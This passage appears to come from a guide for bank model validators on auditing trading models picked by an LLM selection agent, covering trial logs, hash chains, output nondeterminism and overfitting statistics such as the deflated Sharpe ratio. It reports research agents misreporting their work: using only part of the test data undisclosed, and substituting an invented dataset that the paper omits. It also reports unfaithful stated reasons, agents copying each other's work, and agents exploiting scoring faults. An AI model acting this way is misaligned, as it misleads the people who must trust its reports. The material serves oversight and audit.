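The software should open an entry in the trial log for each candidate before the run. Each entry should identify the exact data and code, because written descriptions leave too much out. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes agents that tried to reproduce a published social science study. The article and its supplement left four choices about how to build the sample unexplained, such as how to treat a code for unanswered income questions. The agents made these choices differently from run to run, and the number of respondents varied by up to about 1,000. The study's archived code settled all four. An equity desk makes similar choices about delisted companies, stock splits and missing prices.

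The agent should not be the one to report which data it used. In one project that Luo and colleagues examined, a research system reported 71% accuracy on a test where deliberately mislabelled data should have limited accuracy to about 70%. It had used only part of the test data and did not disclose this in its paper. In another project, the system substituted an invented dataset and recorded in its logs that it did so to save time, but the finished paper did not mention the substitution.

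The same caution applies to the language model's settings. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on synthetic compliance and data-repair tasks. For one vendor's models, the logs showed a temperature of zero, but the software had never sent a temperature, so the vendor's default applied. When the software could not find a decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default label, and the logs did not distinguish these labels from real decisions. The desk should therefore store the exact request it sent and the raw reply, as well as its software's interpretation of the reply.

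A complete entry for the winning candidate might look like this:

| Field | Entry for candidate 137 | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Position in search | 137 of 200, search plan 1 | Job scheduler |
| Time | 9 November 2026, 02:14 to 02:17 | Job scheduler |
| Data snapshot | File 7c1e…a9; 1,000 days, all rows read | Data store |
| Holdout reads so far | None | Data store |
| Code and environment | Code version 4f9b2d1; libraries and hardware in file e03a…5c | Job scheduler |
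| Settings | Boosted trees; depth 4; learning rate 0.05; 300 trees; 22 named features | Job scheduler |
| Random seed | 4417 | Job scheduler |
| Scores | Sharpe ratio 1.60; average VaR score $34,000; daily simulated returns in file b81c…02 | Scoring program |
| Language model | Version requested and version returned, identical; no temperature sent | Gateway |
| Instructions | Research brief, version 3, with results of candidates 1 to 136; full text in file 19da…77 | Gateway |
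| Tool calls | Read results table; changed settings file; submitted job 88213 | Tool server |
| Output and stated reason | "Candidate 121 overfitted at depth 6. Depth 4 should score above 1.4." | Language model, copied by gateway |
| Hash of previous entry | a40f…d3 | Log service |
| Hash of this entry | 5be8…16 | Log service |

The gateway is the program that passes messages between the agent and the language model. The VaR score is the one from the discussion of capital models, and lower scores are better. With normal returns and the desk's daily target of $1 million, the score would average about $27,000 if the volatility forecast were accurate and about $39,000 if true volatility were a quarter higher than forecast. Candidate 137's score of $34,000 is a reason to examine its volatility forecast more closely. The desk would have missed this if it had stored only Sharpe ratios.

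Storing the daily returns of every candidate, including the rejected ones, also lets a validator see how similar the candidates were. The more similar they were, the fewer independent attempts the search made.

After the search, the desk adds a final entry with the reason for the choice and the name of the person who approved it. If the plan's rule picked the winner, that rule is the reason. If someone preferred the third-best candidate because it was simpler, the entry should record that. The approval should include the hash of the exact model file. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes an approval recorded by a separate authorisation server from a confirmation clicked in the agent's own interface. The click is weaker evidence because the agent's own software records it, and neither record shows how much the person understood.

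A bank will probably need to do extra work to get all this from its agent software. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of agents in consumer finance, found that most agent frameworks kept logs good enough for debugging. But in a live deployment, none produced a record of each decision that would have met the legal duty to explain a refusal of credit.

### Chained hashes and missing entries

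A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. To chain a log, the software includes the previous entry's fingerprint when it calculates the next one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone changes the score in entry 57, $h_{57}$ no longer matches the entry. Correcting $h_{57}$ breaks $h_{58}$, and so on to the end of the log.

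Anyone who controls the whole log can still recalculate the 144 fingerprints from entry 57 to entry 200 in well under a second. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone else holds a copy of a recent fingerprint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) does this by periodically writing fingerprints to a blockchain. A bank could get much the same protection by sending the latest fingerprint to internal audit every evening.

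A hash chain cannot show that an entry was never written. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

Comparing repeated runs does not reveal missing entries either. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) recorded 48 runs of two agents on simple reconciliation tasks and then deleted tool calls from the records. Records of the same task matched perfectly before the deletions and still did afterwards, because the same calls were missing from each. Checking for the names of required tools caught half of the altered records, and comparing them with a second record, made by the program that carried out the calls, caught all of them.

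For this reason, the sample entry has several writers. If the job scheduler shows 230 training jobs and the trial log has 200 entries, the desk has 30 jobs to explain. They might be harmless software tests or candidates that someone deliberately left out of the log. The comparison works only if neither the agent nor the desk can edit the scheduler's records.

Zhao argues that a claim about an agent becomes auditable once someone has specified the policy, the period and actions it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding the claim. The desk might claim that the agent never read the holdout data during the search. A single authenticated read in the data store's record would contradict that claim. To support it, the bank also has to show that nobody could reach those 250 days except through the data store, which a copy on an analyst's laptop would undermine. If the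 store's record for one night is missing, the claim is undecidable for that night.

### Replaying a search and repeating it

In a replay, a validator takes the language model's replies from the log and reruns everything else. The validator can confirm that each candidate's code and settings reproduce the recorded score, that candidate 137 still ranks first, and that the instructions before each run contained only the earlier results. A replay makes no new calls to the language model, so it works even after the vendor has withdrawn the version used in the search.

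To repeat the search, the agent starts again with the same brief and data, and the language model writes new replies. If the agent then chose a different forecasting model, this would show that the choice depended partly on chance, but it would not prove that the first log was wrong.

Khatchadourian uses "replay" more broadly, for any repeated run compared with stored records. He also describes an intermediate design, in which the language model generates new responses while its tools return stored results. Stored results are not enough if the agent makes a request that was not made in the first run. In a model search this is easy to solve, because the software can run any new backtest on the same data snapshot.

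### How far language models repeat their outputs

Language models normally choose each token (a word or part of a word) with some randomness, which the temperature setting controls. Identical requests often produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, when the model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test that sent one request 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at a temperature of zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then eight diverged from the other 992.

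The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Busier servers use different batch sizes, so other customers' traffic can change the answer. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%.

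A bank can use this fix if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but with a vendor's model it depends on what the vendor offers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors can also significantly alter responses, especially from reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the rest of the response.

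Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured repetition on financial tasks. They gave five models three kinds of work: answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing database queries and drafting client summaries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for 480 runs in all. At a temperature of zero, these shares of the outputs were identical:

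| Model | Questions on annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The evidence is too thin to support Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusions that larger models are less consistent and that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Only one of the models they tested had more than 100 billion parameters, and Thinking Machines Lab got perfectly consistent answers from a model about twice as large by changing the software that served it. With only 16 runs, even a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. A small model would also probably make a poor selection agent, even if its answers were consistent.

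Agents have more opportunities to diverge, because each step depends on the ones before. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each on 100 synthetic compliance and data-repair cases. On average, 94% to 95% of decisions matched the most common decision for the case. When he compared the full sequence of tool calls, with their inputs and results, agreement fell to between 45% and 52%. In one case, an agent used the same tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated the problem to a person each time. But in one run it worded a search differently and found no history, while the searches in the other two runs found a record of 50 similar cases.

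Those agents chose among only three decisions. A selection agent chooses from an open-ended set of features and settings, so its proposals should match less often. Even if each of the desk's 200 proposals had an independent 95% chance of matching the original, the probability of repeating the whole search would be $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 29,000. The second search might still select the same model after making different proposals.

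*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) offers some reassurance about this kind of variation, but its finding does not transfer well to a model search. In 1,140 runs of six older models on office tasks, at a temperature of 1.0, agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs. Different inputs did not predict failure, since many were just different ways of writing the same name or date. In a model search, the inputs are the candidates, so changing the tree depth from four to six produces a different model.

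Gao and Xiao ran the experiment closest to the desk's situation. They gave 150 coding agents the same ten years of trading data on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and asked each to test the same six hypotheses about market quality. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had shrunk by 4.6% a year. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the agents' volume estimates.

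The language model's version affected these choices. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures, while every agent using Claude Opus 4.6 chose another. If a vendor updates the language model, a repeated search could therefore favour different candidates.

A bank can repeat a search ten times to see how often the same kind of model performs best. The bank should log those runs too, because a desk that adopts the best model from all ten has tried 2,000 candidates.

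### The agent's stated reasons

According to the sample entry, the agent proposed a depth of four because a deeper model had overfitted. That reason is sensible, but it may not have influenced the proposal.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation includes what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the answer changes. If the model switches to the hinted answer but its explanation never mentions the hint, the explanation is incomplete. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several such experiments and reports that models frequently switch without mentioning the hint. It also cites work showing that a model can keep writing out reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

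Other results are more encouraging. According to the same review, written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the researchers tested only one type of hint. A long calculation in the agent's reasoning is therefore better evidence than a one-line justification such as "Depth 4 should overfit less", which a model could write without working anything out.

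Luo and colleagues asked a system called Agent Laboratory to pick four datasets from a list of 20 to test its method on. The datasets had meaningless names, and their order changed at random in every run. In 945 runs that produced a choice, the system took the first four on the list 82.4% of the time, whereas a random pick would do so once in 4,845 attempts. Luo and colleagues did not grade the system's explanations, but in most of those runs an explanation based on the datasets' merits would have missed the real cause, which was their position on the list. This was a 2025 system, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order.

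Gao and Xiao saw something similar when they showed their agents the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switching should have been toward that measure. Gao and Xiao attribute the switching to imitation.

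The desk can test the agent's recorded reasons. The log holds the full instructions that preceded candidate 137, so the desk can resend them 20 times unchanged and 20 times without the result for candidate 121. If the agent proposes shallower trees equally often in both cases, that result probably did not prompt the proposal. The desk can also shuffle the list of permitted features and see whether the agent's preferences change. These tests require no backtests, so they do not increase the number of candidates tried.

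For most purposes, a validator does not need to know why the agent proposed a candidate. The case for adopting candidate 137 has to rest on its data, design and test results, which are the same whatever prompted the proposal. A false reason does harm when someone accepts it as the model's economic rationale and stops looking for a better one.

### The cost of full logging

Storage costs very little for a search of this size. If each result adds 500 tokens to the history the agent receives before its next proposal, the instructions for 200 candidates total about 10 million tokens, or roughly 40 megabytes of text. A snapshot of 100 features for 500 stocks over 1,000 days takes 400 megabytes, and the desk needs only one copy because every entry can refer to it by its hash. The daily returns of all 200 candidates take less than two megabytes.

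Higher-frequency data takes up more storage. Gao and Xiao's agents worked with about 66 gigabytes of trades and quotes, so it made sense to give them all read-only access to one copy. A bank that searches such data every night would have to store each day's additions and corrections separately.

Confidentiality is a more serious drawback. The log shows how to build a trading strategy and lists everything that did not work, both of which would be useful to a competitor. It may also include licensed market data that the bank has no right to keep after a contract ends. Storing only hashes would avoid both problems, but as Khatchadourian points out, a hash can show that a value has changed without showing what it was. Zhao suggests that the independent record should hold only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on access and retention. The job scheduler's record could be limited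 in this way, since it needs to show how many jobs ran but not which features they used, though the desk would still have to keep the full content somewhere.

The log should also be closed to the agent itself. In trial runs without strict isolation, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied each other's work. If next year's agent can open this year's log, it can start from candidate 137 and may also see how that model did on the 250 days of holdout data. Those days would then no longer be a fair test of the new search's models.

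The volume of records is harder to deal with. An agent that tries 200 candidates a night produces 50,400 entries in a year of 252 trading days, too many for anyone to read in full. Programs can do most of the checking. They can compare the log with the job scheduler's count, confirm the hashes, look for holdout reads and recalculate the winner. A person can then read the entries for the top few candidates, any that failed a check and a random sample of the rest. A language model can review more of the entries, but the 74% accuracy in Luo and colleagues' test is a reason not to rely on its verdict alone.

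It makes more sense for a bank to log every search in full than to keep full logs only for models it considers material. A trading model can become material later, when it is too late to start a log. Recording a search also takes much less work than reviewing the log, so the bank can record everything and base the depth of its review on the model's materiality.

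## Testing whether the chosen model beats chance

A complete trial log can show that candidate 137 scored best of the 200 candidates the agent tried, but not that the model can forecast. Some candidate had to come first even if none had any skill, so the winner's Sharpe ratio of 1.6 reflects both whatever skill it has and the luck that helped it rank first.

### Why the best of many candidates looks good

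*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) illustrates the problem with a newsletter scam. Suppose a swindler sends a free stock-market newsletter to 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise next week and half that it will fall. Each week after that, he writes only to those who received the correct prediction and splits them in half again. After ten weeks, ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row and may be willing to pay for the eleventh, though they would not be impressed if they knew about the other 10,230 recipients.

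A backtest of many candidates works in much the same way. When a strategy has no skill, the Sharpe ratio measured over $y$ years has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. The desk's 1,000 days are about four years, so the standard error is about 0.5. The ratios of 200 worthless candidates would scatter around zero with that standard deviation, and the best would lie far out in the right-hand tail. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected best ratio among $N$ independent candidates:

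$$\text{expected best ratio} \approx \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{y}}, \qquad m_N = (1-\gamma)\,a_N + \gamma\,b_N$$

Here $a_N$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $1/N$, and $b_N$ is the value it exceeds with probability $1/(eN)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. The weight $\gamma \approx 0.5772$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. For 200 candidates, $m_N$ is 2.77, so the best of 200 worthless candidates should show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.77 × 0.5, or 1.4.

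Short histories make the problem much worse. With one year of data, the best of ten worthless candidates has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent configurations should expect to find one with a ratio of at least 1, even if all of them are worthless.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this threshold into a test that also allows for returns that are not normally distributed. In daily terms, the threshold and the deflated value are

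$$S_0 = m_N\sqrt{V}, \qquad DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S-S_0}{s}\right)$$

$$s^2 = \frac{1 - gS + (k-1)S^2/4}{T-1}$$

- $S$ is the winner's daily Sharpe ratio, $s$ is its standard error, and $T$ is the number of days.
- $N$ is the number of trials, $m_N$ is the multiplier defined above, and $V$ is the variance of the trials' daily Sharpe ratios.
- $g$ is the skewness of the winner's daily returns, which is zero for a normal distribution and negative when large losses are more common than large gains.
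- $k$ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme days are more common.
- $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

The deflated value is the probability that a model whose true ratio was exactly $S_0$ would have scored lower than the winner did. Researchers usually require at least 0.95. With normal returns, $s$ is very close to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the desk can do the calculation in yearly terms, where the standard error is about 0.5:

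$$DSR \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.6-1.38}{0.5}\right) = \Phi(0.43) \approx 0.67$$

Candidate 137 therefore fails. To reach 0.95 after 200 trials, it would have needed a ratio of about 2.2, or its actual ratio of 1.6 over more than seven and a half years.

The 0.67 does not mean that the model has a 67% chance of having skill. The summary page for López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd's *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* lists this kind of confusion among five common errors. A direct calculation is slightly more favorable to the model. A single worthless candidate has a 0.07% chance of reaching 1.6 in four years, so a search over 200 independent ones has about a 13% chance of finding at least one that does. The deflated test is stricter because the winner must exceed, by a further margin, the best result that luck would produce on average. Neither test rules out luck at the usual 5% level.

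The result depends heavily on the number of trials:

| Trials in the log | Expected best ratio if none has skill | Deflated value of a ratio of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Above 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 1.38 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 | 1.72 | 0.40 |

If the log showed only 10 of the 200 trials, the same model with the same returns would score about 0.95 and roughly pass. No one could tell from the returns that 190 candidates were missing. The test is reliable only if the log is complete, which is the strongest statistical reason for having something other than the agent count the runs. The last row shows the case where the desk runs the search ten times and keeps the best result.

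The number of trials counted varies widely in published work. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) deflated the Sharpe ratios of its planned strategies for all 545 trials in its records, including those scored on other measures. With only 139 test days, the threshold Sharpe ratio for one strategy was 0.26 a day, or more than 4 a year, far above anything the paper had found. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026), a study of trading PepsiCo against Coca-Cola shares, reports a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423 for the best of 901 policies.

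*Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) is less convincing. It gives a deflated value of 0.978 for a ratio of 1.63, based on a rough count of 50 configurations, and interprets it as the probability that the true ratio is above zero. But putting its stated threshold of 0.93, 756 days, skewness and kurtosis into the formula above gives about 0.88. A validator should recompute a deflated value, because it is easy to make a mistake that is hard to see.

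*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the desk's search. A language-model agent built strategies for large US stocks from approved components, and the software recorded every evaluation. Using GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026, the agent found a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on 2017–2021 data, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. After 102 trials, the threshold was 1.21 and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86. On data from 2022–2025, which the agent never saw, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it returned 4.7%, compared with 40.8% for holding all the stocks.

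A second search with Claude Sonnet 5 did no better. Its best strategy's ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33. But four years is too short to prove either strategy worthless. The 95% confidence interval for the later ratio of the first search's strategy ran from −0.80 to 1.14.

### Candidates that resemble or build on each other

The figure of 1.4 assumes that the 200 candidates are independent. Many of the desk's candidates are probably boosted trees with slightly different depths, and their returns rise and fall together. If every pair of candidates has the same correlation $\rho$, the expected maximum is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.98 and candidate 137 scores 0.89. At a correlation of 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.62 and it passes with a score of 0.98.

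Someone who wants the model approved therefore has a reason to argue that the candidates were nearly identical. The desk can check this claim against the daily returns it stored for every candidate. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) groups similar trials into clusters, combines the strategies within each cluster and counts each cluster as one independent trial. Alternatively, the desk can keep $N$ at 200 and calculate $V$ from the candidates' actual Sharpe ratios, which will lie close together if the candidates are alike. It should not reduce $N$ and also use the smaller $V$ from the full set, because that would count the same similarity twice.

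An agent can also break the assumption in the opposite direction, by building new candidates out of earlier winners. Suppose it tries 100 independent, worthless strategies and then combines the ten best in equal parts as its 101st candidate. Those ten have an average ratio of about 0.87 by luck alone. Since their returns are independent, combining them multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{10}$, to about 2.7. The threshold for 101 trials is only about 1.3, so the deflated value is above 0.99 for a strategy with no skill.

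This is a serious weakness for selection agents, since combining what has worked so far is an obvious strategy to try. The desk could address it by running placebo searches. It would shuffle the order of the days, subtract each stock's average return, rebuild all the features from the shuffled prices and give the result to the same agent with the same brief and budget. This leaves nothing to find, so the best score shows how well the agent's way of searching can do by luck. Without skill, the real search would beat all of 19 placebo searches roughly one time in 20. The comparison is approximate because shuffling also destroys the tendency of turbulent days to cluster.

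Non-normal returns matter less here. With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, both plausible for a stock strategy, the standard error rises by about 6% and the deflated value falls from 0.67 to 0.66. In the PepsiCo and Coca-Cola study, the study's own adjustment also made almost no difference. The formula also assumes that one day's return doesn't help predict the next day's volatility, which is false for stocks. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a standard error for a common model of volatility clustering that the desk could use instead.

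### Comparing forecasts with a benchmark

The deflated Sharpe ratio tests a trading result. The desk also needs to know whether the chosen model forecasts risk better than a simple benchmark, such as the standard deviation of the last 60 days' returns. White's reality check can test this because it works with any score the desk can calculate for each day. Its null hypothesis is that the best candidate is no better than the benchmark.

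1. For each day and each candidate, subtract the candidate's error score from the benchmark's. A positive difference favours the candidate.
2. Average each candidate's differences over the $n$ days, multiply by $\sqrt{n}$ and note the largest result among the 200.
3. Create an artificial history by joining randomly chosen blocks of consecutive days until it has $n$ days. Use the same days for every candidate.
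4. Calculate each candidate's average difference in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one. This removes any true advantage and leaves only luck. Multiply by $\sqrt{n}$ and note the largest result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions whose largest result exceeds the one from step 2.

Using the same days for all candidates preserves the correlations between them, so nobody has to estimate the number of independent trials. Drawing blocks instead of single days preserves some of the dependence between neighbouring days. White also showed that, under fairly mild conditions, the candidates do not need retraining on each artificial history, so the test takes little computation.

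The test requires a daily series for every candidate, and it becomes too lenient if any are missing. White notes that a researcher who wants to account for other people's searches of the same data also needs the results of those searches.

Poor candidates can also distort the reality check. It treats every candidate as exactly as good as the benchmark, so a few dozen bad and erratic ones can raise the threshold for significance and hide a real improvement. Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, published in 2005, divides each candidate's average difference by its standard error and largely removes the influence of candidates that are clearly worse than the benchmark. It is the better choice for a selection agent, which is likely to try some very bad candidates.

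Either test suits the volatility forecast, where each of the 1,000 days carries some information. Both would be less informative about the 99% VaR score, because losses should exceed VaR on only about ten of those days and the average score depends on a few of them. Both tests also give only an accept-or-reject result. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019) describes a method that gives a confidence interval for the true Sharpe ratio of the selected asset, adjusted for its having been picked because its ratio was the highest. The interval is more useful to a desk deciding how much money to commit.

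### The probability of backtest overfitting

A third approach tests the selection procedure instead of the chosen model. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) estimates how often the candidate that does best on one half of the data does worse than the median candidate on the other half.

1. Put the daily returns of all $N$ candidates into a table, with one row per day and one column per candidate.
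2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks. With 16 blocks, the desk would have 62 days in each, about a quarter of a year, and eight days left over.
3. Choose eight of the blocks as the selection half and use the other eight as the test half. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each one, find the best candidate in the selection half and its rank in the test half.
5. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of the 12,870 cases in which that candidate ranks below the median.

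If selection is pure luck, the chosen model should land above or below the median about equally often, so the PBO should be near 50%. In one example, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules for the best. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and a PBO of 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, while the PBO fell to 13%.

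The suggested 5% cut-off would reject the second rule too, although it had found a real pattern. The PBO can also be high when all the candidates are good and similar, because none of them wins consistently. When nearly all of them are bad, it can be low, as in Gencay's GPT-4.1 search, where the PBO was only 1% because the winner kept its rank among mostly losing strategies while its advantage disappeared. On a different set of funds, the PBO was 80%, and the agent's choice did do badly later.

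A selection agent poses a more basic difficulty because it uses earlier results to choose its next step. For such searches, Bailey and colleagues say the columns should contain only the final outcome of each search, not the intermediate steps. Under that rule the desk's 200 candidates make one column, and there is nothing to rank. Gencay put every recorded candidate into the table instead. That still measures whether the ranking persists, but not quite what the procedure was designed to measure. The PBO suits a grid or random search, where the candidates do not depend on each other's scores. To follow the rule, a desk with an agent would have to repeat the whole search many times and compare the winners.

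Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the PBO to guide the search. An agent with access to the PBO would find candidates that score well on it, as it would with any other measure.

### How holdout data wear out

The desk has 250 days of data that the agent has never seen. If it tests candidate 137 on them once, it doesn't have to correct for the other 199 candidates, because luck on the earlier data doesn't affect results on the new days. Bailey and colleagues criticise holdout tests for ignoring the number of trials, but that criticism applies mainly when researchers try something else after a failed test.

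A single test on unseen data is still weak evidence. With one year of data, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1, so a worthless model has a 16% chance of showing a ratio above 1. A model whose true ratio is 1.6 would pass the usual 5% significance test less than half the time. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of unseen data to pass that test with reasonable confidence.

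Reusing the holdout days soon makes the test worthless. Suppose the winner fails on them, so the desk tries the second-best candidate, then changes the features and tries again. If the desk tests 20 independent candidates with no skill, the formula gives an expected best ratio of about 1.9. That is higher than the 1.6 that won the original search, and it would look like strong confirmation to anyone who didn't know about the other 19 tests.

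An agent can overfit a validation set without seeing the data, because the scores alone carry information about them. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which studies research agents in general, describes how an agent can adapt to the particular samples in a validation set through feedback on its models. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from the model's results on 32 of them. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on the data that guided the search fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a model that the agent never received results for, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

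The size of the effect varies. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on machine-learning competitions in which research agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had picked their final entry by test score instead of validation score. It attributes the gap partly to using the same validation data for the search and the final choice. The desk does this too, since the 1.6 comes from the same days that guided the agent's search.

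*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes Thresholdout, a program meant to make holdout data last longer by limiting what the researcher learns from it. The program compares each candidate's results on the training and holdout data. If they are close, it returns only the training result, which the researcher already had. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. A researcher can therefore check a huge number of candidates as long as few of them overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) argues that each bad candidate still leaks some information, which limits how many the program can handle.

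The method would probably not help this desk much. Even without overfitting, a model's ratio on 250 days will often differ from its ratio on 1,000 days by more than 1, so the tolerance would have to be so wide that most worthless models would pass. The simpler rule is to count every look at the holdout days and deflate the result by that count. After a few looks, the desk should wait for new data. Bailey and colleagues describe two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the following six months of prices.

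### What the language model already knows

Waiting for new data also helps with a problem that older search programs did not have. The data store can stop the agent from opening the holdout file, but the language model's training data may cover the same period. If the desk's 250 days ended in early November 2026 and that training data ran to the end of March 2026, it could include information about which stocks and sectors did well on about 100 of those days. The other 150 days would give a standard error of about 1.3.

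Most experiments have tested language models that make the forecasts themselves. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained models from scratch on text up to fixed dates and compared portfolios based on models with and without knowledge of the test period. That knowledge raised the Sharpe ratio of one model from 3.20 to 3.65. In a second family of models, it raised the ratio from 3.37 to 3.52 for the base version and from 0.86 to 1.46 for a fine-tuned one. A third family showed no such pattern, but it forecast poorly with or without the knowledge. Training a separate model for each date is the cleanest way to exclude later information, but such models are small and would be weak selection agents.

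Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to suppress a model's memory of past outcomes while it is answering. Their method first finds a prompt that makes the model recall those outcomes, then reduces the influence of that recall on the answer by an amount that depends on how confidently the model remembers the company and date. They tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on five very large US companies. For the most affected model, average returns in the period covered by training fell by 67.1%. For the three larger models, results for 2025, which the models had not seen, stayed close to the original ones. A working method should produce this pattern, but five famous companies are the easiest case for a model to have memorised. The method also has to change how the model generates text, which a bank generally cannot do with a vendor's model.

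Other researchers try to detect the problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimates how strongly a model remembers each company and period, and then tests whether its forecasts are more accurate where its memory is stronger. The test needs neither retraining nor access to the training data. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses four checks on currency forecasts:

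- whether the model remembers when economic data came out;
- whether GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 differ in accuracy after GPT-3.5's training data end;
- whether the model has memorised the link between economic data and later currency returns;
- how a portfolio built only from the returns that the model remembers would have performed.

The last check is particularly useful, because it gives the desk a benchmark for how much memory alone could earn.

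Such biases may explain a good part of the published results. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) summarises the FINSABER evaluation, in which much of the apparent advantage of language-model strategies disappeared after the researchers controlled for look-ahead bias and the exclusion of failed companies.

The desk's plan bars forecasts written by a language model, which removes the most direct way for knowledge of the test period to leak into the results. The agent could still propose a feature because its training data showed that such features did well in 2024. This kind of leak is harder to detect and probably weaker. In Gencay's experiment, GPT-4.1's training data covered more than half of the 2022–2025 test period, and the strategy it designed still failed in that period. A language model's training data also describe thousands of trading ideas that other people tested on the same years of prices,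 and even a perfect log of 200 trials omits them. The desk can reduce both problems by using a language model whose training data end before the holdout period begins, and it should give most weight to results from after that date.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

The agent is instructed to raise a score, and a fault in the data or the scoring code can raise it as easily as a good forecast can. Over 200 attempts, the search will tend to find such faults even if the agent does not intend to cheat. *AIRA_2* notes that ordinary programming errors can inflate validation scores, and a candidate with an inflated score is the most likely to be selected.

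None of the statistical tests above can detect a leak of future data into a model. To demonstrate this, Gencay gave one strategy the next day's return as a feature. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the later one, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the maximum. The holdout data didn't expose the leak because they contained it too. Anyone would be suspicious of a Sharpe ratio of 35, but if a subtler leak added 0.5 to the ratio, the model would look good.

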